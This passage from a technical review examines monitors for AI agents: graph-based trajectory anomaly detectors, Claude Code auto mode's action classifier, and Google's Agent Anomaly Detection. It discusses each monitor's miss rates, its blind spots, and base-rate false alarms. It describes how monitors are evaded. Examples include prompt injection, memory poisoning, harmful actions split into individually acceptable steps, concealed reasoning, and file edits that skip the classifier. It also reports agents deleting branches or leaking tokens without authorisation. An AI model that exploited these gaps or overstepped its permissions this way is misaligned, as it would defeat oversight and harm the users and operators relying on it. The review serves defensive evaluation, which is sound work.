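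To test the detector on unfamiliar work, the researchers trained a version without any household tasks and then tested it on those tasks. It detected faulty sessions almost as well as a version that had seen such tasks, with a macro-F1 of 83.1 against 83.8 per cent. It named the faulty step correctly 38.3 per cent of the time, against 52.5 per cent for the other version. An operator with a new type of agent could perhaps use such a detector to pick out suspicious sessions, but the step it named would usually be wrong.

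### Graphs for several agents working together

Suppose the shop divides refunds among three agents: one reads the customer's message, one decides on the refund, and one pays it. A hostile instruction in the message might pass from the first agent to the third while each agent's own sequence of actions looks normal. A single list of steps represents this poorly because it does not show which agent gave each instruction and which received it.

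He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, proposed recording a multi-agent system as a graph, with agents and tools as nodes and messages and tool calls as edges. One version of the graph holds every connection the design allows, and another holds what happened in a particular session. A language model evaluates the nodes and edges of the second graph separately as it grows. An agent that uses a tool outside its role makes a node suspicious. A message that changes a refund amount without authority makes an edge suspicious, even if both agents are otherwise behaving well. He and colleagues demonstrated the idea on an email assistant and on Microsoft's Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents. Advani describes that evaluation as qualitative, so it cannot be used to estimate how many attacks the monitor would miss.

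Later systems replace the language model with a trained graph network, in which each node repeatedly updates its vector using those of its neighbours. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, use one to check messages before delivery. Their system places each message in a simulated copy of the team and lets its effect spread for several rounds. A decoder trained on clean traffic then tries to rebuild the result. If the rebuilding error is too large, the system blocks or regenerates the message. The threshold is

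$$\text{median} + 3 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD},$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of normal errors from their median. Unlike a standard deviation, it barely changes when a few legitimate sessions are enormous.

In simulated teams of eight agents, attacks succeeded 34.6 per cent of the time without a defence, 16.5 per cent with the best earlier method and 5.4 per cent with SAIGuard. About four fifths of the improvement over the earlier method was against one kind of attack, which plants false information in an agent's memory. The success rate of prompt injection, where hostile text redirects an agent, fell only from 9.1 to 8.5 per cent. SAIGuard's main advantage is that it acts before the receiving agent does anything.

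The strongest overall detection figures for a successor to SentinelAgent come from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skynet*. Here the nodes are steps, and the edges show order, delegation and the flow of data. Skynet trains only on normal sessions, but it also creates near misses from them by breaking one rule at a time, for example by removing a hand-off or extending a loop of retries. It makes a harmless variant of each session too, for example by reordering independent steps. Two networks learn to place each session close to its own variant and away from both the near misses and other normal sessions. One network uses what each step is, and the other uses how the steps connect. Skynet then groups the normal sessions into 150 clusters. A new session's score is its squared distance from the nearest cluster centre:

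$$S = \min_k \lVert z - c_k \rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the session's vector and $c_k$ the centre of cluster $k$. Having many clusters matters, because agents have many normal ways of working. With a single centre, recall fell from 94.8 to 65.6 per cent.

Skynet detected 89.4 per cent of 808 anomalies from three public benchmarks, with a false positive rate of 0.89 per cent (five of 562 normal sessions). It detected every anomaly in two of the benchmarks and 82.7 per cent of those in the broadest, ATBench. Its detection rate was lower for the attacks that leave a session looking most normal. On ATBench, it detected 74 per cent of the cases in which hostile text reached the agent indirectly, through something it read.

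However, all 562 normal sessions came from a different dataset from the anomalies, so Skynet may partly have learned to recognise sessions from an unfamiliar source, whether or not anything went wrong in them. Its perfect recall on 13 hallucinations adds to this suspicion, because the network relies largely on categories such as role, action type and tool, which an invented fact may leave unchanged.

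ATBench itself has about 500 safe sessions that could have served as a control. When Zavrak trained and tested detectors on both halves of ATBench, the best detector had an AUROC of only 0.784, catching 61 per cent of attacks and flagging 21 per cent of safe sessions. The methods differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but Skynet's false positive rate on ATBench's safe sessions could be far above 0.89 per cent.

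It is also uncertain whether the graph itself helps. In Zavrak's main test of single-agent sessions, the best graph network reached 0.917 and a similar network without the graph reached 0.896, both well behind the tree-based classifiers. Removing the network that processes Skynet's connections lowered recall by about four points. But the complete system's recall differed by more than five points between the main experiment and the separate run in which Zhang and colleagues tested its components, so the four-point drop may be noise.

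### Anomalies written by a language model

Trajectory Guard and TrajAD both depend on faults that a language model wrote, and such faults may be easier to spot than real ones. In TrajBench, a model wrote everything after the corrupted step, while the normal sessions came from AgentBank unchanged. A detector could do well by noticing where the writing style changes, which would also reveal the corrupted step. Human reviewers checked 500 examples and agreed with the labelled fault type in 96.2 per cent of cases and with the labelled step in 94.5 per cent. This confirms that the labels are accurate, but not that the detector responds to the fault rather than the change in style. A better check would be to have the same model rewrite the second half of normal sessions without adding an error, and then count the false alarms.

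The faults may also be too obvious. For Trajectory Guard, GPT-5 was instructed to generate steps that were "syntactically plausible but semantically wrong", whereas an attacker wants the meaning to look right too. Zavrak's results show that less obvious faults can be much harder to detect. The detector's recall was 87 per cent when an attack altered both a tool's inputs and its outputs, but 37 per cent when it altered only the inputs, for instance by substituting one file path for another. Changing the payout card number in an otherwise normal refund also alters only the inputs.

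Synthetic training data can cause false alarms as well. Zavrak cites a classifier, trained by other researchers on 35,000 synthetic traces, that wrongly flagged 66.7 per cent of benign data. Advani acknowledges that training and testing on generated faults risks circularity, and relies on RAS-Eval and Who&When to reduce that risk. The two datasets can't reduce it without normal sessions, and the RAS-Eval attacks are themselves scripted.

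### Failures that agents produced themselves

Several datasets from 2026 use agents' own errors rather than planted ones. The largest is *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which contains 31,264 runs of OpenClaw agents, powered by six models, on a public set of tool-use tasks. Of the runs that passed the task's own test, 9.3 per cent still contained a process fault that a test of outcomes alone would miss, such as ignoring an error or writing data before resolving an ambiguity.

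A 12-billion-parameter detector trained on this data reached an F1 of 0.729, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4, without such training, reached about 0.43. The small untrained models in the TrajAD study missed many faults, but the untrained models here flagged too many sessions (42 to 50 per cent, when only 14.8 per cent were faulty). The trained detector flagged 18.2 per cent of sessions and caught 81 per cent of the faulty ones.

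The detector's score of 0.729 depends partly on the proportion of faulty sessions in the test set. The reported figures imply a false positive rate of about 7 per cent, and with equal numbers of faulty and normal sessions the same detector would score about 0.86. The lower score is therefore not evidence that real failures are harder to detect than synthetic ones. A small model can evidently learn to recognise natural errors if it trains on them. Its lead over GPT-5.4 is less certain, because the same annotation procedure produced both the training and the test labels, mostly without human checking, and the detector could have learned that procedure's labelling patterns. The procedure's labels matched independent human labels on 93.3 per cent of 300 sessions.

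Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied quieter failures. Their agent, built on the open model Llama 3.1, served simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and they judged success by the final state of the database. It failed in 596 of 660 sessions, usually by giving up politely with the task unfinished. They compared detectors that had no examples of failure to learn from:

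| What the detector uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's internal activations, compared with successful sessions | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated cycles of actions | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Rarity of the session's graph | 0.619 |
| Meaning of the text, compared with successful sessions | 0.551 |
| A language model's estimate that the session failed | 0.433 |

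Counting an agent's steps identified failures better than either the cycle detector or the graph detector. A trained detector may therefore have learned little more than to count steps, unless tests show that it outperforms a step count. Using activations, the numbers inside the agent's model as it chooses a step, worked better, but the AUROC was only 0.624 for failures without any tool error. Operators who rent a model from a provider usually cannot read its activations.

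Comparing the text gave an AUROC of 0.805 when GPT-4o wrote the simulated customer's messages, but 0.547 when a local open model wrote them. This is good evidence that a detector's score can depend on which model wrote the test data, even when the failures are real.

Naagarajan and Streif found a similar shortcut in naming the faulty step. On their data, a rule that always named the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time. The labels caused this, because when an agent gives up, no single action has ruined the task, and by convention the label goes on the point where it stopped. By replaying the sessions, the researchers could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of the 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting a method's gain over the best such rule, and several published systems keep a clear advantage on other datasets after this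 correction. In the TrajAD study, models scored 71.5 per cent on step numbers, which suggests that positions were partly predictable there too.

Human annotation avoids some of these shortcuts. *AgentRx* (2026) uses hand-labelled failures, and *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) introduces two sets of human-labelled sessions, which average 29 and 120 steps. These sessions are far longer than those on which Trajectory Guard's performance already weakened. The people labelling *TRAJDEBUG*'s sessions first saw suggestions from three language models, so their labels may not be fully independent of what a model can detect.

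*AgentRx* defines the critical step as the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. Nobody can identify that step as it happens, because the agent might still recover. A live monitor has to decide without seeing the rest of the session, so accuracy on complete records will tend to overstate its live accuracy. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) uses a more realistic measure. It counts a failure as detected only if the monitor stops the session at or after the critical step, and it limits how many successful sessions the monitor may stop by mistake. But it does not distinguish between stopping at the critical step and stopping many steps later.

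A detector can flag a failure many steps after it begins. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes a session in which an agent failed to find the right tool at step 1 and admitted at step 11 that it could not reach the log it needed. The paper's detector, which scores every step, gave step 1 an unremarkable anomaly score and step 11 a high one. That agent only wasted time, but an agent with payment tools could have sent money during the nine steps between.

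## Language models as reviewers of single actions and whole sessions

A monitor can stop a harmful payment only if it checks the payment before the agent sends it. An operator can use a second language model for this check. The model doesn't need a baseline of normal behaviour or labelled failures, because the operator can describe in ordinary words what the agent is allowed to do.

Language models can review an agent's single actions (action classifiers) or its whole sessions (trajectory monitors). Claude Code's auto mode is an action classifier, and both Anthropic and outside researchers have measured its error rates. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection is a trajectory monitor, and Google has published how it works but apparently not its error rates.

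### Handing approval to a classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It used to ask the developer to approve each of these actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, reports that users accepted 93 per cent of the requests and over time paid less attention to what they were approving. Users who tired of the prompts could switch them all off.

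Anthropic has logged internal incidents involving unsupervised agents. One agent deleted branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a live database. Anthropic calls these actions overeager, meaning the agent was trying to do its job but took a step the user hadn't authorised.

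In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier built on a Claude model decides whether to approve a call. If the classifier rejects the call, Claude Code blocks it, gives the agent the reason and tells the agent to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in a terminal or code editor have started in auto mode by default on every plan since version 2.1.283.

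### What the classifier receives

Many tool calls never reach the classifier. Claude Code allows anything that only reads, such as opening a file or searching the code. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because a developer can review those through version control, the software that records each change. The classifier checks the rest: shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, calls to outside services, and the launch of subagents (helper agents that take over part of a task). Users can add their own permissions, but auto mode suspends any broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

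For each checked call, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's own prose and everything the tools returned. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier by claiming that the user has already agreed, and keeps hostile text in a file or web page from reaching the classifier directly. For example, if a file tells the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier doesn't see the file, but it does see the call that would send them and the user's messages, which contain no such request.

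This omission can leave the reviewer unable to apply a rule. For example, the refund agent's reviewer might have a rule that refunds may go only to the card that paid. The refund call contains a card number, but the original card number is in the result of the order look-up, which the reviewer would not see under Anthropic's design.

When Anthropic added the agent's prose and the tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier performed worse on overeager actions, perhaps because the transcript was longer and contained more of the agent's framing. When Anthropic gave it only the tool calls, without the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

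A separate probe scans tool results for hostile instructions before the agent reads them. If it finds something suspicious, it attaches a warning and lets the agent continue. To succeed, such an attack therefore has to mislead the agent, despite any warning, into making a tool call that the classifier accepts.

### The rules it applies

The classifier follows a written prompt that requires it to judge an action by its effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the script's contents. It must also treat everything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to clean up old branches does not authorise a mass deletion, and a question such as "can we fix this?" is not an instruction.

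More than 20 default rules describe what to block, in four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking data | Mass deletion of cloud storage, sending internal data outside |
| Weakening security | Switching off logs, changing the agent's own permissions |
| Crossing trust boundaries | Running code from an outside repository, searching for usable passwords |
| Bypassing review or affecting others | Releasing software to live servers, altering jobs the agent didn't create |

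Operators can change the rules, list exceptions and name the systems they trust. By default, the classifier trusts only the repository the user is working in. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that one engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. In August, Anthropic described another kind of rule, for data leaks, that the classifier is never supposed to waive, even if the user asks.

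### Why the second look lets more through

The classifier's fast filter answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to block when in doubt. Most calls pass and run at once. If the filter flags a call, a reasoning stage examines the same transcript again and thinks in writing before it decides. Anthropic measured the filter alone and then the two together:

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | With the reasoning stage |
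|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

It may seem odd that more thought produces more misses, but it follows from the design. Claude Code blocks a call only if the filter and the reasoning stage both object. The reasoning stage can therefore release calls that the filter flagged, but can't flag any that the filter passed. If $r_1$ is the filter's recall, and $r_2$ is the share of flagged bad actions that the reasoning stage also blocks, then

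$$\text{recall} = r_1 \times r_2.$$

For overeager actions, the filter's recall $r_1$ is 0.934 and the overall recall is 0.83, so the reasoning stage's recall $r_2$ is about 0.89. The reasoning stage therefore releases roughly 11 per cent of the dangerous actions it reviews. Anthropic accepts this because the stage also releases about 95 per cent of the false alarms. The filter alone would wrongly block about one in 12 checked calls. Adding the reasoning stage reduces that to about one in 250, and a blocked agent usually has to retry just once.

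In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it may take a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The 17 per cent is also a rough figure. It represents about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. It leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may well be the hardest for a classifier to catch too.

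### People and the classifier on the same commands

Whether a miss rate of this size is acceptable depends on who would otherwise be checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment on human approval with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through the session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and a research company recorded whether the tester approved it.

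The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent, including 800 that a tester had approved. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

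The study is good evidence that people who click through dozens of prompts are poor reviewers, but weaker evidence about a careful engineer. The testers weren't working on their own code and had no live system at risk, so they probably read less closely than someone responsible for a customer database would. They knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, but the study didn't measure that effect.

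The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study did not test the cases where the classifier tends to go wrong. The published results give no false positive rate for either side, even though a tester could have caught every dangerous command by refusing every prompt. Anthropic, which makes the product and commissioned the study, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

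Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, according to the August article. Plans may have more wrong with them, but people probably also review better when they are asked rarely and about the whole task.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so a mode whose harmless sessions are flagged more often would look safer than it is.

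Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack agents with hostile text in web pages and other material. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is only weak evidence that the classifier works, because just 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against the same models with no reviewer, which left auto mode with less than one successful attack in 720 to prevent, on average. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about reviewers in general. Attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time when that model had full access, and 5.83 per cent when OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reviewed its actions automatically. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer, which may perform differently.

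Some agents and attackers have got past reviewers of this kind. When the safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, the classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it.

Counts of blocked actions are less useful than these tests. At the software company Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May included a block, and Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier works. False positives alone could produce the same figure. With a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent per checked call, a session with 26 checked calls has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one wrongful block. One Gusto engineer did find that the blocks he encountered made sense. He also switches out of auto mode and verifies each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure.

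### An independent test with an 81 per cent miss rate

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits. They wrote 128 requests covering four routine tasks in software operations: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". Only one job in the queue fits that description, but others have very similar names. For each request, the researchers decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to touch.

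The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 affected an off-limits item, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81.0 per cent. It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions, a false positive rate of 19.8 per cent.

Part of the explanation is that 93 of the actions were edits to files in the project folder, which skip the classifier:

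| Actions | Off limits | Missed | Acceptable | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits, never checked | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The test environment kept its lists of jobs, services and stored files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it often used the tool it had and edited the list directly, with no devious intent.

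The test probably exaggerates the harm these edits would do in an ordinary company, where removing a line from a local list would not delete the file in cloud storage. But some teams run live systems from configuration files, where an edit can have the same effect as a command. The gap seems to have persisted. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an October comparison of approval systems for coding agents, ran a recent version of Claude Code and reports that file operations already allowed inside the working directory still skip the classifier.

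The classifier also missed 70.3 per cent of the off-limits actions it did check, so file edits explain only some of its misses. It was more likely to flag actions when a request concerned live or shared systems, but was not much better at distinguishing the user's items from other people's. Across all actions, the false positive rate rose from 9.2 per cent in low-risk settings to 34.8 per cent in high-risk ones, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1 to 74.7 per cent.

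Auto mode made little difference to the final results. The agent completed 29.7 per cent of the tasks safely without any permission check and 32.8 per cent with auto mode. This gain of four tasks out of 128 could be due to chance, since the researchers ran each request once per mode.

### Why 17 per cent and 81 per cent can both be right

A miss rate is an average over a particular collection of bad actions. Anthropic's collection came from ordinary work, where an agent occasionally oversteps and someone notices. Ji and colleagues built theirs by putting permitted and forbidden items side by side, so that nearly every decision depended on the exact scope of the user's permission. They state that the two rates are not comparable.

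The classifier would probably do poorly on such a test, judging by Anthropic's own account of its misses. It tends to recognise danger but misjudge consent, and these requests are almost entirely about consent. It also doesn't receive the tool results, which show who owns each job. When a user asks for stale jobs in a range of tickets, the classifier can read her request and the agent's command but can't check which of the named jobs are hers.

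The false positive rates differ for a similar reason. Auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of an ordinary day's tool calls, most of which come nowhere near breaking a rule. In the independent test, each acceptable action closely resembled a forbidden one.

An operator's own miss rate will depend on the mixture. If a share $q$ of the agent's bad actions resemble those in the independent test and the rest resemble Anthropic's, then

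$$\text{miss rate} = 0.81\,q + 0.17\,(1-q).$$

The miss rate is about 20 per cent when $q$ is 5 per cent, and 49 per cent when $q$ is 50 per cent. A developer working alone in her own repository is probably near the low end of this range. A team whose agents cancel jobs on a cluster shared with other teams should expect a miss rate well above 17 per cent.

The independent figures are limited to one agent model in April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, labelled the actions, though a human reviewer agreed with it on 44 of the 50 that the researchers rechecked. One of the four jobs, deleting stored files, produced 78 of the 115 misses, and without that job the miss rate would be 64 per cent.

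### When every step is acceptable

Suppose the online shop lets its refund agent offer a voucher of up to £10 as an apology. A customer mentions that the box was dented, and the agent offers her £10. She adds that the courier was late, and it offers another £10. By the end of the conversation she has raised eight small complaints and has £80 in vouchers for headphones that cost £60. Each voucher was within the limit and answered a real complaint, so a reviewer has to add up the vouchers to see that the total is wrong.

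The classifier in auto mode receives earlier tool calls, so it could in principle work out the total. But its task is to decide whether the next call is acceptable, and the history may even make it more likely to approve that call. Anthropic found that the classifier missed some actions because it took an earlier approval of a similar action as permission for a new one. It could likewise take the first seven vouchers as permission for the eighth.

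*Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026), which adapts the ATBench test set to two more agent systems, lists a distinct type of failure in which calls that look harmless individually cause harm together. Its example is an agent that reads sensitive data, forwards it and then erases the traces.

Auto mode includes a small trajectory monitor that applies only to subagents. A subagent receives the main agent's instructions in place of user messages, so every task appears authorised. The classifier therefore checks each task before the main agent hands it over. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its full list of actions in case hostile text redirected it. The classifier can then only attach a warning to the results, because the actions have already happened.

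### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google sells a trajectory monitor as a separate service for companies that run agents on its cloud. In September, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* that the monitor was in private preview, so customers had to request access. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*, it works alongside an older Google service that looks for known signs of intrusion, such as connections to malicious addresses.

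Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that reads an agent's logs and traces in OpenTelemetry format and analyses them in three layers. Statistical models and small machine-learning models scan all the traffic and pick out unusual sessions. A language model then examines those sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation. The final layer examines individual tool calls, along with their arguments and conversation history.

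Pogorelec illustrates this with an agent that answers questions about stock. Its tool returns part of the inventory per call. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule. A catalogue of 20,000 items would take 200 calls, and a baseline of past sessions could show that this is unusual. The baseline could not show whether the user is a manager doing a stocktake or a competitor copying the catalogue, but a language model reviewing the conversation might be able to tell.

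Each finding has a severity level, a plain-language explanation and a recommended action, and appears in the same Google console as the company's other security alerts. Google is also working on a way for customers to describe their own anomalies in ordinary language and test the descriptions on past traffic. The shop could use this to write a rule about the total value of vouchers in one conversation.

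Google's built-in detectors follow a list of the ten main security risks for agents from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation. They cover four of the ten:

| OWASP category | What Google's service looks for |
|---|---|
| Tool misuse (ASI02) | Dangerous combinations of tools, altered arguments, hostile text that redirects the agent |
| Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | Actions under authority that the agent borrowed, inherited or faked |
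| Cascading failures (ASI08) | Endless loops, repeated retries, faults that spread between agents |
| Rogue agents (ASI10) | An agent that abandons its role, bypasses safeguards or departs from its instructions |

Google adds resource exhaustion, in which an agent uses far too much computing power, text or network capacity. Some of these problems are much easier to detect by counting than others. An endless loop produces hundreds of calls, so the statistical layer has a good chance of detecting it. But if an agent departs from its instructions in a single message, its statistics may still look normal.

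Google's language model examines only the sessions that the statistical layer flags, so it cannot catch bad sessions that the layer misses. The same limit applies to auto mode's two stages. If the statistical layer flags half of the bad sessions and the language model confirms 95 per cent of those, the service catches 47.5 per cent, and a better language model could raise this to at most 50. Auto mode's fast filter is a language model with instructions to block when in doubt, and it flagged 93 per cent of overeager actions. The recall of Google's statistical layer is unknown. Zavrak's detector, which also had to work from metadata in one version, separated attacked sessions from normal ones only slightly better than chance on unfamiliar tasks, though Google's layer may use richer data.

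Google's overview gives no false positive rate, recall or detection delay for the service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) for 6 to 23 November do not mention the service. An operator who tries the preview could run it on a few dozen sessions with known faults and count how many it flags to get a first estimate of recall.

### Delay, cost and context

An action classifier makes the agent wait, but it can stop the harm it detects. In one of three cases Anthropic lists from its own offices, an agent attempted to kill processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran, whereas a monitor that reads logs would have reported them after the jobs were gone.

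Google Cloud makes the opposite choice. Its service works from telemetry outside the agent's own workflow, so it adds no delay. The overview calls the results "near real-time" but gives no figure. The inventory agent could have handed over the whole catalogue before anyone read the alert. This design is better suited to a slow leak over several days, or to a fault that will recur in later sessions, where an alert after the first occurrence could prevent the rest.

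Checking every call also takes a lot of compute. If a session has $n$ checked calls, each adding the same amount of text, and the reviewer reads the whole transcript before each decision, it reads $n(n+1)/2$ portions of text, while a monitor that reads the finished session once reads $n$. For 100 calls, that is 5,050 portions against 100. Anthropic reduces the compute needed by exempting safe tools, limiting the fast filter to a one-token answer, and reusing the stored input when the reasoning stage runs. Google uses models that need less compute to pick out sessions, and gives the language model only those sessions.

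The designs differ most in how much context the reviewer gets. OpenTelemetry leaves out the full text of prompts and responses by default, and Salesforce decided not to read it in its own monitoring. Google requires customers to record this text, and its monitor also evaluates the agent's reasoning. A reviewer can use this material to check who owns a job or which card paid for an order, but it can also contain hostile text or a persuasive excuse, both of which Anthropic keeps away from its classifier.

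After Apollo's tests, Anthropic restored some context without that risk by giving the classifier facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of these facts. Similarly, the shop's payment system could send the reviewer a record of which card paid for each order.

An agent's reasoning can reveal its purpose before any action does. Suppose the refund agent writes that it will split a large refund into small ones so that nobody checks the total. A monitor that reads this can raise an alarm at the first small refund, even though that refund looks ordinary. Anthropic regards this kind of monitoring as complementary to its own. Block rules can still be triggered by the actions of a model that conceals its reasons, while monitoring the reasoning may expose a model whose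 actions look harmless. An agent that wrote nothing suspicious and kept each action within the rules would get past both, unless someone checked the combined effect of its actions.

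## False alarms, rare events and where to set the threshold

Anthropic's action classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of ordinary tool calls and catches 83 per cent of overeager ones. How likely a blocked action is to be harmful depends both on these rates and on how rare harmful actions are.

### From error rates to precision

Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate. Harmful actions that the detector flags make up a share $\pi R$ of all actions, and acceptable actions that it flags make up a share $(1-\pi)F$. By Bayes' rule, precision is

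$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, 100 of them harmful. This base rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, because Anthropic collected its harmful examples separately from its ordinary calls and its results therefore do not show how often agents overstep. At Anthropic's error rates, the classifier would catch 83 of the 100 harmful actions and wrongly block about 4,000 acceptable ones. Its precision would be 83 out of 4,083, or about 2 per cent.

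Even perfect recall, catching all 100 harmful actions, would raise precision to only 2.4 per cent, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 4 per cent. For half of the blocks to be justified, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 12,000.

The argument comes from computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical site with a few dozen computers that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised false alarms on one record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised false alarms on one record in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be real. Axelsson thought a security officer would soon learn to ignore such a system. He acknowledged that his base rate was subjective.

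Whether 2 per cent is too low depends on what happens after an alarm. A false block in auto mode usually leads to one retry, so 4,000 of them in a million actions may be tolerable. If a person instead spent five minutes reviewing each flagged action, the company would pay for 340 hours of work to find 83 harmful actions.

The absence of an alarm can also mislead. Only about one unflagged action in 59,000 would be harmful, but mostly because harmful actions are rare. Without a detector, one action in 10,000 would be harmful.

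### Converting a benchmark score

Many test sets contain about as many bad sessions as normal ones. If a paper gives only precision $P$ and recall $R$, a reader can recover the false positive rate from the number of sessions of each kind:

$$F = R \times \frac{N_{\text{bad}}}{N_{\text{normal}}} \times \frac{1-P}{P}.$$

Trajectory Guard had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.91 on 836 faulty and 1,000 normal sessions. It therefore caught about 761 faulty sessions and raised about 49 false alarms, a false positive rate of about 4.9 per cent. With the same error rates, its scores change with the share of bad sessions:

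| Share of sessions that are bad | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 45.5% (the test set) | 94% | 0.92 |
| 1% | 16% | 0.27 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.04 |

An operator could improve on the results in the lower rows by raising the threshold. Advani chose the threshold with the highest F1 on a balanced validation set, which suits traffic where about half of the sessions are bad. A higher threshold would raise fewer false alarms but miss more bad sessions. The published scores cover only one threshold, so they don't show how much recall the operator would lose.

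In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured a drop of this kind on email. They trained BERT, a small language model, to recognise phishing and spam. Its precision fell from 99.2 per cent when about half of the emails were bad to 70.7 per cent when 2 per cent were.

### False alarms over a long session

A false positive rate per action also understates how often a long session runs into trouble. If each of $n$ acceptable actions has an independent chance $p$ of a false block, the chance of at least one is

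$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

At 0.4 per cent per action, a session of 200 actions has a 55 per cent chance of at least one false block.

The blocks are probably not independent. An agent that rewords a blocked command may well trigger the same objection again, and a project with unusual tools may have many blocks while others have none. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits that hold under any kind of dependence. The chance of at least one block lies between $p$ and the smaller of $np$ and 1, which for these 200 actions is between 0.4 and 80 per cent.

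False blocks average 0.8 per session whether or not they cluster. If they cluster, they affect fewer sessions but occur several times in each. Clustering makes interruptions more likely, because auto mode stops to ask the user after three blocks in a row. Independent false blocks would cause that in about one session in 79,000. But if the classifier also rejects half of all retries, a quarter of initial false blocks lead to two more and interrupt the session.

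Misses can cluster too. If an agent takes three harmful actions and the classifier's errors are independent, it will catch at least one of the actions 99.5 per cent of the time. But most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from misreading the user's consent, and a classifier that makes this mistake once is likely to repeat it on the next two actions.

### What 52 cases can show

The range of 9 to 30 per cent for Anthropic's true miss rate is a Wilson interval, a range of true rates that are compatible with a test result. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ cases, its ends are

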